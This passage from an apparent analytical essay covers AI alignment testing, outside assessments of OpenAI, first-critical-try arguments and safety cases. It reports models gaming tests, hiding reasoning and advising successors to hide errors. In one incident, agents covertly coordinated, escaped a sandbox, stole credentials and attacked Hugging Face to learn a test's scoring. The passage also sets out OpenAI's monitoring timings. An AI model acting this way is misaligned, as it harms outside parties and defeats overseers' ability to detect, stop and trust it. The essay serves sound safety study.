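According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, the study's researchers showed that awareness of being tested made models scheme less. At least part of the measured improvement therefore probably came from models behaving well because they were being tested. In another talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Hobbhahn distinguished a model that has become honest from one that tells the truth only because it is being tested. The second might be trying to please whoever grades it, or might be waiting for a chance to act differently.

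Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its joint work with OpenAI has shown that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues, which is roughly what Wentworth's argument predicts. The greater test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra, noted earlier, fits the same pattern. So do claims by unnamed sources, relayed in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, that some internal models concealed their reasoning during safety tests.

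In one case, however, repairs evidently did more than improve a test score. OpenAI built tests from the misbehaviour of its long-running model and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in real use. OpenAI attributes the value of such tests to their resemblance to real work in content and length. The company did its own monitoring, so it may have missed some of the remaining faults.

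### Tests that training never touches

A held-out test is one whose results the developer never uses to train or select a model. Teachers similarly keep exam questions out of practice papers. Pupils who have memorised the practice answers will do well on those papers and badly in the exam.

In the example above, 40 faults remained in the model but no longer showed up in the developer's tests. If a held-out test can detect half of them, it will reveal 20 faults in a model that passed every other test, and the developer will learn that the repairs are unreliable.

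If the developer repairs those 20 with the same methods, ten will disappear and ten will remain but stop showing. The model will then have 50 faults and pass both tests, so the developer will need a third test to find out that faults remain. A held-out test becomes less useful once it has guided repairs, and a company that releases a model every few weeks can quickly run out of them. It is better to change the training method after a bad result, then build a new test for the next model.

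Selecting among models also makes a test less informative, though more slowly. If a company tries 20 versions and releases the one with the best score, part of that score is luck, and the version may have weaknesses that the test doesn't cover.

Keeping a test secret doesn't stop a model from recognising it as a test. A held-out test with an obviously invented company and a suspiciously convenient chance to cheat may produce the same false good behaviour as the old tests. Replaying real conversations reduces this problem because they come from ordinary use. But no held-out test can detect a harm like that of leaded petrol, or one that nobody thought to look for.

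### Rejecting a model or training it to pass

Suppose a company has a detector for deception, such as a program that reads a model's internal activity. The company could reject any model that sets off the detector and start again from an earlier version, or it could include the detector's output in the reward and train the model until it no longer sets off the detector. The second option is usually cheaper, but it directly rewards the model for evading detection.

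Suppose half of the models a company makes are deceptive, and its detector catches 90% of those and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 models, it would flag 45 and miss five. If the company rejects the 45, it keeps 50 honest models and five deceptive ones, so about 9% of the models that pass are deceptive. If it instead trains the 45 until they pass, and half become honest while half learn to avoid detection, all 100 will pass and about 28% of them will be deceptive, roughly three times the share that rejection leaves.

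Rejection works well only if the company's methods produce honest models fairly often. If 99 models in 100 were deceptive, about ten deceptive models would pass for every honest one. Training a large model is also very expensive, so a company can't discard many, though it can return to a version saved earlier in training or repeat only the post-training.

If engineers change their recipe after each rejection and keep whatever gets past the detector, they are doing slowly by hand what reinforcement learning would do automatically. Wentworth makes the same point about organisations, where problems can stay hidden even if no employee tries to hide them, because the people and practices that produce good-looking results survive. A company can reduce this selection pressure by limiting attempts and keeping a second detector that engineers don't consult while they work.

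### Repairing the cause

Wentworth recommends addressing root causes, which requires finding them. Suppose a coding agent often claims to have finished work it hasn't done. If the developer penalises every report that a judge recognises as false, the agent might learn to write more convincing false reports. The developer might instead discover that the original training rewarded reports without checking the work. It could then make the reward depend on whether the code runs, so that the agent no longer gains by pretending.

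OpenAI trained GPT-5 to acknowledge its limits or ask for clarification when a task was impossibly large or vague. The company says this and similar measures reduced deception but were not perfect.

A repair to the cause of a fault should also work in situations the developer didn't train on, so a held-out test can help show whether it succeeded. But finding the cause is hard, since developers can rarely trace a behaviour to particular weights. Several causes may contribute to one fault, and some may be hard to remove. OpenAI expects scheming to arise when training makes a model trade off competing objectives, but almost any useful assistant has to do that, for example when it must be helpful and also refuse some requests.

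### Letting outsiders look

Outside assessors can keep their own tests, and they have less reason than the developer to be satisfied with a good score. They also need to see how the model was trained, since it may be hard to tell from the finished model how a fault disappeared.

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar promise, Sam Altman pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that, according to OpenAI, the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House Accord it had signed in September.

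| Assessor | What it will examine | Access and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with training data, saved versions of models, monitoring records and approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that the company missed | Saved versions, records and monitoring results from that run |
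| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, with findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce will look for what OpenAI's tests don't cover, and METR will look for failures the tests didn't catch. Apollo will first examine whether training itself gives models a reason to subvert control, which matters because a model that learned to subvert control could also learn to hide it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's earlier finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that advised its successors to hide errors from users.

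The agreements also give assessors some protection. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo may explain publicly how any restriction affected its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce is taking no payment and will report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact confidential material, but the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will receive the full report.

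Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones the public knows least about. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

Critics mainly object to the narrow scope and to OpenAI's control over it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with staff matter because "They tell you what you're missing." A list of approved documents and people is a poor way to discover questions nobody thought to ask. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee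 who isn't on the approved list. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves both the individual assessors and the staff they may meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the assessors' own announcements support this objection. In October, METR had proposed that outside researchers should ideally have the same kind of access to code and infrastructure as an employee. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than what METR had proposed.

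thezvi welcomes the agreements as a start, but points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro, and an assessment of a single training run could miss most of the others.

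Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. thezvi reports that the stated reason for the dismissals concerned improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. He argues that other employees may now be more reluctant to speak to assessors, whether or not OpenAI was justified.

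OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Some of the restrictions have legitimate reasons, since a leak of the company's training methods or model weights could do a lot of damage. But security doesn't explain why METR's scope had to exclude past incidents.

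More access would not be enough without time to use it. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the dispute grew in early December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and Apollo could ask for more. He said assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors,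 and could contact staff. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell how far OpenAI limits access.

Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Apollo is supposed to check, among other things, the claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use, and a single reinforcement learning run, however large, contains little evidence about that.

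## Failures that leave no second try

Outside assessors who miss a fault in one model can look for it again in the next, unless the fault has already done irreversible damage. Critics of iterative development think that AI could do such damage, and that testing and repair would then come too late, however well developers did them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this objection in *Existential Risks* (2002). He classified risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. An existential risk affects all of humanity and could cause extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Trial and error can't work for such risks, he wrote, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." People have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before it has ever happened.

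Bostrom expected people to find it hard to manage risks that allow no second try, because they had learned to manage danger from events such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the world wars, which were terrible for those involved but left others alive to draw lessons. His first example of a man-made existential risk is the first atomic bomb, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. The fear turned out to be groundless, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people have to decide based on what they know at the time. The physicists had to rely on calculation, since testing the fear would have meant setting off the explosion they were worried about.

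### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this reasoning to AI in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He thinks people could probably work out alignment if they had unlimited attempts, as they have in other sciences. But a sufficiently intelligent system could kill everyone if it were misaligned, so alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system that intelligent.

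He argues, roughly, that developers can't train a dangerous system by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. But a much more intelligent system has options that weaker systems lacked. It may be able to overpower its operators, and it may understand that it should behave well until it can. He concludes that some faults may appear for the first time in conditions where they are fatal.

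Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made the same case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but those tests never quite reproduce conditions in space, and engineers can't repair the probe once it is far from Earth. They conclude that governments should stop the development of superintelligence everywhere.

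Losing the chance to try again greatly lowers the odds of success, even with a fairly good method. Suppose an alignment method has a 30% chance of working each time developers apply it. If they can survive their failures and try ten times, the chance that at least one attempt works rises to 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Engineers in ordinary fields may look more competent than they are because most people see their products only after many attempts.

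The risk would continue after a successful first critical try, because developers would go on to build stronger systems. If each new generation had a 2% chance of an irrecoverable failure, the chance of at least one such failure in 20 generations would be about 33%.

### What the objection assumes

The objection needs three premises. The first is that a break separates the conditions in which developers can test safely from those in which failure is catastrophic. The second is that lessons learned in the safe conditions do not carry over. The third is that the resulting loss is irrecoverable. People who reject the conclusion usually reject only one or two of these premises.

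It helps to put the premises into a formula. Let *t* be the chance that the lessons transfer, *a* the chance that alignment works if they do, *b* the chance that it works if they don't, and *u* the chance that a failure is irrecoverable. Then:

**risk of irrecoverable loss = (1 − (*t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *b*)) × *u***

If there is no break, *t* is close to 100%. Nobody knows the real values, but invented ones show what the two sides are arguing about. Suppose *a* is 95% and *b* is 20%:

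| Chance that lessons transfer | Risk if half of failures are irrecoverable | Risk if one failure in 20 is irrecoverable |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 21% | 2% |
| 10% | 36% | 4% |

In the middle row, further work on today's systems might raise *a* from 95% to 99%. That would lower the chance that alignment fails by only two percentage points, from 42.5% to 40.5%. Raising *t* from 50% to 60% instead would lower it to 35%. A developer who takes the objection seriously should therefore spend less effort perfecting results in familiar conditions and more finding out whether those results hold when conditions change.

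LeCun denies the first premise, that a single moment will separate harmless systems from lethal ones. He says AI advances gradually and in many fields at once. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, doubts the premise too, and expects developers to be able to keep testing as abilities grow.

A model's danger can rise suddenly even when its ability grows gradually. A model can improve by a few per cent and gain entirely new options in the same week because its developer has connected it to the internet. Automated AI research could also make the steps larger. In late September 2026, a group including senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft warned that such automation might be imminent and that people could lose control of it, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026).

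OpenAI's leaders now accept something close to the first premise as well. Altman and Brockman have warned that even an aligned system could escape control if it far exceeded human understanding, which implies that experience with weaker systems is no longer enough beyond some level of capability. InfoCom reports that OpenAI thinks society should decide how far beyond that level anyone may go.

Paul Christiano's June 2022 reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, is the best-known answer to the second premise. He accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but denies that people can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures before then. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. Researchers can reproduce the failures they fear on a small scale, in systems too weak to do much harm. For example, they can train a weak model to deceive its overseers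 and check whether their methods detect the deception.

This is a good reply, and much of the research described earlier follows it. Researchers have planted faults for auditors to find and trained models against covert action. Leike's plan at OpenAI took the same approach, using an automated researcher to help align stronger systems. He and Barak think researchers can solve alignment largely by experiment.

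Yudkowsky answers that a model trained to deceive differs from one that has worked out for itself that deception would succeed. The weaker model can't overpower anyone, so researchers can't observe what it would do if it could. They can only place it in an imitation of that situation, and it may recognise the imitation. OpenAI conceded in its July 2026 account of the long-running model that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use.

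Christiano also argued that in most fields, people whose product doesn't work have to solve the problem before they can go on. An AI company can build a stronger system without having solved alignment, because the weaker one seems to work well enough. Optimists mention this point less often. Christiano thought this difference made the scientific problem only somewhat harder but the institutional problem much harder.

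**The irrecoverable loss.** People and other systems might stop a misaligned system before it killed anyone. Barak has argued that humanity could survive even a misaligned superintelligence, as long as aligned systems controlled far more computing power. The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise also lowers *u*, because it helps society recover from failures.

However, the defenders may share the fault, especially if they are copies of the same model. A loss can also be irrecoverable without being immediate, as when a company publishes the weights of a model that later turns out to be dangerous.

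Yudkowsky and Soares would set *t* very low and *u* close to 100%, whereas Christiano would set *t* much higher. Neither side can measure these numbers directly without making the critical try. The nearest thing to evidence is failures in strong but not yet catastrophic systems, such as the serious failure of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

### How a test became an attack

The break-in at Hugging Face began with a test of whether OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI ran the models as agents in a sandbox and switched off some safeguards so the results would show their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, an unreleased research model carried out much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

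The sandbox had no ordinary internet connection, but agents could install software from a shared internal server. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), used a talk by OpenAI to reconstruct what happened before the break-in. The first five rows of this table follow his account:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During a training run, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave files on the shared server |
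| The following days | An agent that lacked a necessary file left a note asking whether any other agent had it, and others began using the server as a message board |
| 26 May | Agents gained indirect access to the internet for the first time |
| 26 June | Agents took control of the server through a flaw that nobody had known about |
| 4 July | Their activity overloaded the server, and OpenAI deleted the messages and repaired the flaw |
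| 11–13 July | Agents escaped through a different flaw and attacked Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out |

OpenAI confirmed its responsibility when, after its own investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. It admitted the breach publicly on 21 July, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* (2026).

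METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents worked together. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack and counted about 17,600 actions over several days (Shivam, *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, 2026). When one route failed, the agents looked for another. They also used a coding environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal as a base outside OpenAI.

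The damage was small for an intrusion of that size. Hugging Face said the agents reached no customer content except the solutions to the test, which were stored in five datasets. The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info* (2026) adds that the incident exposed credentials for four accounts on four services.

OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for the test's solutions to cheat. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Either way, the agents were trying to do well on a test, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. OpenAI initially treated the incident as a security problem, but it says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it has since understood that the models were resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

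That change of mind affects how to repair the fault. On 4 July OpenAI closed the hole the agents had used and removed their messages, which is a normal response to a security problem. But the agents still tended to look for another hole, and a week later they found one.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's earlier monitoring didn't cover the tests in which the attack began. In August the company extended it to all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that involved tools and models at least as capable as Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how the new system works:

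1. A classifier inspects the model's internal activity at every token for signs of trouble.
2. Automated investigators examine anything suspicious, including the model's actions, its reasoning where available, and the full sequence of events.
3. The system should alert people within 30 minutes of a concern arising.
4. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

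The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. When OpenAI replayed the July records through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026).

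That is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened in July. The escape of 20 September was a fairer test, since the agent used a fault nobody had prepared for. The monitors detected it quickly, but OpenAI was slow to stop the work. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

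If the July agents spread their 17,600 actions over three days, they averaged about four a minute. At that rate they could take about 600 actions in the two and a half hours that OpenAI needed in September, but only two or three in 35 seconds. The shorter time helps only after somebody has decided to stop them. They could take about 240 actions during the 30 minutes allowed for an alert and the further 30 for checking it.

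In November, OpenAI drew the lesson that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

### Breaches at other companies

Similar incidents happened at other companies, so OpenAI's security was not the whole explanation. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that dated back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had set the tests up incorrectly, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Google and Meta also disclosed that models had escaped from tests and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (2026), which carries a New York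 Times investigation.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, told the newspaper that this was "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI. He blamed its poor security and careless training for giving the models such tendencies, but said other companies weren't much better. Several companies made similar mistakes within a few months, which suggests that the mistakes are easy to make under the usual pressures.

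All of these harms happened before the models' release or during tests separate from it, so a careful staged release would not have prevented them. They also show that testing for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous, because a developer has to remove a model's safeguards and encourage it to attack to find out the worst it can do. The test becomes more dangerous as it becomes more realistic, so a developer who makes it safer learns less about the conditions that matter. OpenAI's test in July was realistic, but the only barrier between a real company and agents capable of attacking it was a sandbox the agents could escape.

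### A warning, or a failed containment

People who favour iterative development can fairly call the July incident a recoverable warning. Nobody died, Hugging Face contained the intrusion, outsiders investigated it, and OpenAI reorganised its research systems. When another agent escaped in September, OpenAI noticed within minutes. The July incident also supports Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, since researchers could observe agents cooperating without permission and going beyond their task in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. On this reading, a company that had waited for a complete theory of alignment would have learned much less about how agents behave together.

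Critics say the developers wrongly believed they had contained the test. If the agents had been capable of irrecoverable harm, the same mistake would have left nobody to improve the monitoring. Critics can also point to the many earlier signs OpenAI had. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May and had disabled a server on 4 July. Months before the attack, two employees had warned executives by email that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, the Times reported. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took such concerns seriously but recognised a need to move faster.

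Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited OpenAI with improving its security but said its report "makes the case against self-monitoring better than we ever could."

The record supports both readings, which concern different premises. The much faster response in September is evidence that at least some lessons transfer from one incident to the next. But the record is also evidence that companies don't reliably act on a lesson until somebody gets hurt, which was Christiano's worry about institutions. On the first critical try, they would have to act before anybody is hurt.

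The incident gives little evidence of whether a later failure would be irrecoverable. thezvi would accept some expected interference with other people's systems if the damage stayed well within OpenAI's ability to pay and the company did pay, but he considers unlimited damage a very different matter. Sean Heelan, whom he quotes, takes the stricter view that a developer should run reinforcement learning only if it can guarantee that outsiders won't suffer, and he says any difficulty in giving that guarantee is the laboratory's problem.

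### An argument before the step

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer has to make this argument before anything goes wrong. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965, and the aviation, rail and oil industries later used it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI companies too should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

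Requiring a developer to argue convincingly that a step is safe before taking it fits the problem of the first critical try better than ordinary testing does, because nobody has to wait for a failure. If the developer can't make that argument, it doesn't take the step.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains how engineers in established industries build a safety case. They first list the hazards, or possible sources of harm, and estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. They remove a hazard if they can, or else make the harm less likely or less severe. Then they record the remaining risk and name somebody responsible for accepting it. The safety case connects this work to a main claim through a series of smaller claims.

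Feakins and colleagues give an example for AI. Its main claim is that a system won't lead to a catastrophe. It rests on claims that the developer has controlled two hazards: the ability to help make weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, which is much the same as scheming. Each of these claims is divided into what the developer did during development, at release and afterwards, with evidence for each part.

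Some critics think most safety cases for AI begin far too late. In the published sketches, researchers mainly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests haven't found anything wrong with it. That argument would be unacceptable in aviation, where getting through tests without a crash isn't enough to show that an aircraft is safe. Its safety comes from decisions engineers made throughout its design, and they use tests, such as firing birds into an engine, to check those decisions.

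The usual method of limiting risk is hard to apply to extreme harms, even when developers begin early. Engineers generally multiply the probability of a harm by its severity. Under British regulation, they should reduce the result until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", so they may stop when a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If the harm is 1,000 deaths and a measure lowers its probability from 1% to 0.1%, the measure saves nine lives on average, which a regulator can compare with its price. But if the harm has no upper limit, neither does the product, for any probability above zero. The calculation then no longer shows when to stop, and somebody has to choose a probability that society will tolerate.

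### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star". It admitted that making them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear plants would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) that OpenAI's guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

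The developer has to argue that three kinds of protection are good enough. Training should not reward bad behaviour, the sandbox should contain the model, and monitoring should catch what gets past both. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜, 2026) gives the fullest account of the procedure. After a team writes its safety case, another employee looks for holes in it, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent that the team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants records that nobody can alter, access for auditors, and public reports after serious incidents.

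The dissent is a sensible answer to a familiar weakness that engineers call "paper safety", where a company writes its safety case to justify a decision it has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has criticised safety cases for their effect on people's thinking and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case should organise that work. Whether a safety case does so at OpenAI depends largely on whether a dissent can actually stop a run when a release date is close.

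Probably the most useful rule is that staff must be ready to pause every run that depends on a safety case if they find something that could invalidate it, such as a new security hole. A safety case for the July tests would have relied on the claim that agents couldn't communicate with each other or leave the sandbox. The outage on 4 July contradicted the first part and cast serious doubt on the second. Under the new rule, OpenAI would have had to stop and write a better argument rather than just repair the server.

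### Why the argument still depends on tests

A developer can replace trial and error with argument only as far as the argument's premises are known to be true. Physicists could calculate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere because they had a good theory of nuclear reactions. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a neural network will do, so a safety case for AI has to get most of its premises from tests:

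| Claim | Likely evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't leave its sandbox | Strong models tried to escape and failed | The next model is stronger, or many agents work together |
| The model wouldn't try to leave | It behaved well in alignment tests | It recognised the tests |
| Monitors would notice an escape | They caught past escapes in a replay | The next escape looks different |
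| Staff could stop the model in time | A drill took 35 seconds | Nobody gives the order, or the model has already copied itself elsewhere |

Safety cases therefore have all the earlier problems with tests. Feakins and colleagues cite OpenAI and Apollo's reduction in covert actions as an example of risk reduction that a safety case could use. But the same experiment showed how hard it is to tell whether a model is behaving better or just recognising tests better, and a safety case that cited only the improvement would hide that doubt.

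The chance that the argument itself is wrong can also matter more than the risk it calculates. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, provided that its assumptions hold, and that the true chance is one in 1,000 if they don't. If the developer is 95% sure of the assumptions, the overall chance is:

**0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00005**

That is about one in 20,000, or 50 times the figure in the safety case, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that an assumption is false. Making the calculation more precise would hardly help, so the developer would do better to look for false assumptions, which is the purpose of the dissent.

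thezvi thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company fully adopted them, but that even all of them together would not make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is uneasy about relying on a list of risks, since a list leaves out what nobody has thought of. He also wants OpenAI to count an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. That is a good proposal, because a blocked attempt contradicts the claim that the model wouldn't try, while doing no damage.

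By November OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. The company could test these by having their writers estimate beforehand how likely each one is to hold, then comparing the estimates with what happens. If the writers were 95% confident in each of 20 safety cases for recoverable steps, about one should fail. If five failed, the writers would almost certainly be overconfident, because accurate 95% estimates would produce five or more failures only about one time in 400. A developer with such a record should not trust its own 95% estimate for a step it couldn't reverse. A good record would be more reassuring, but it would come entirely from systems whose failures people could survive, and Yudkowsky and Soares would ask why it should apply to a system whose failure people would not survive.
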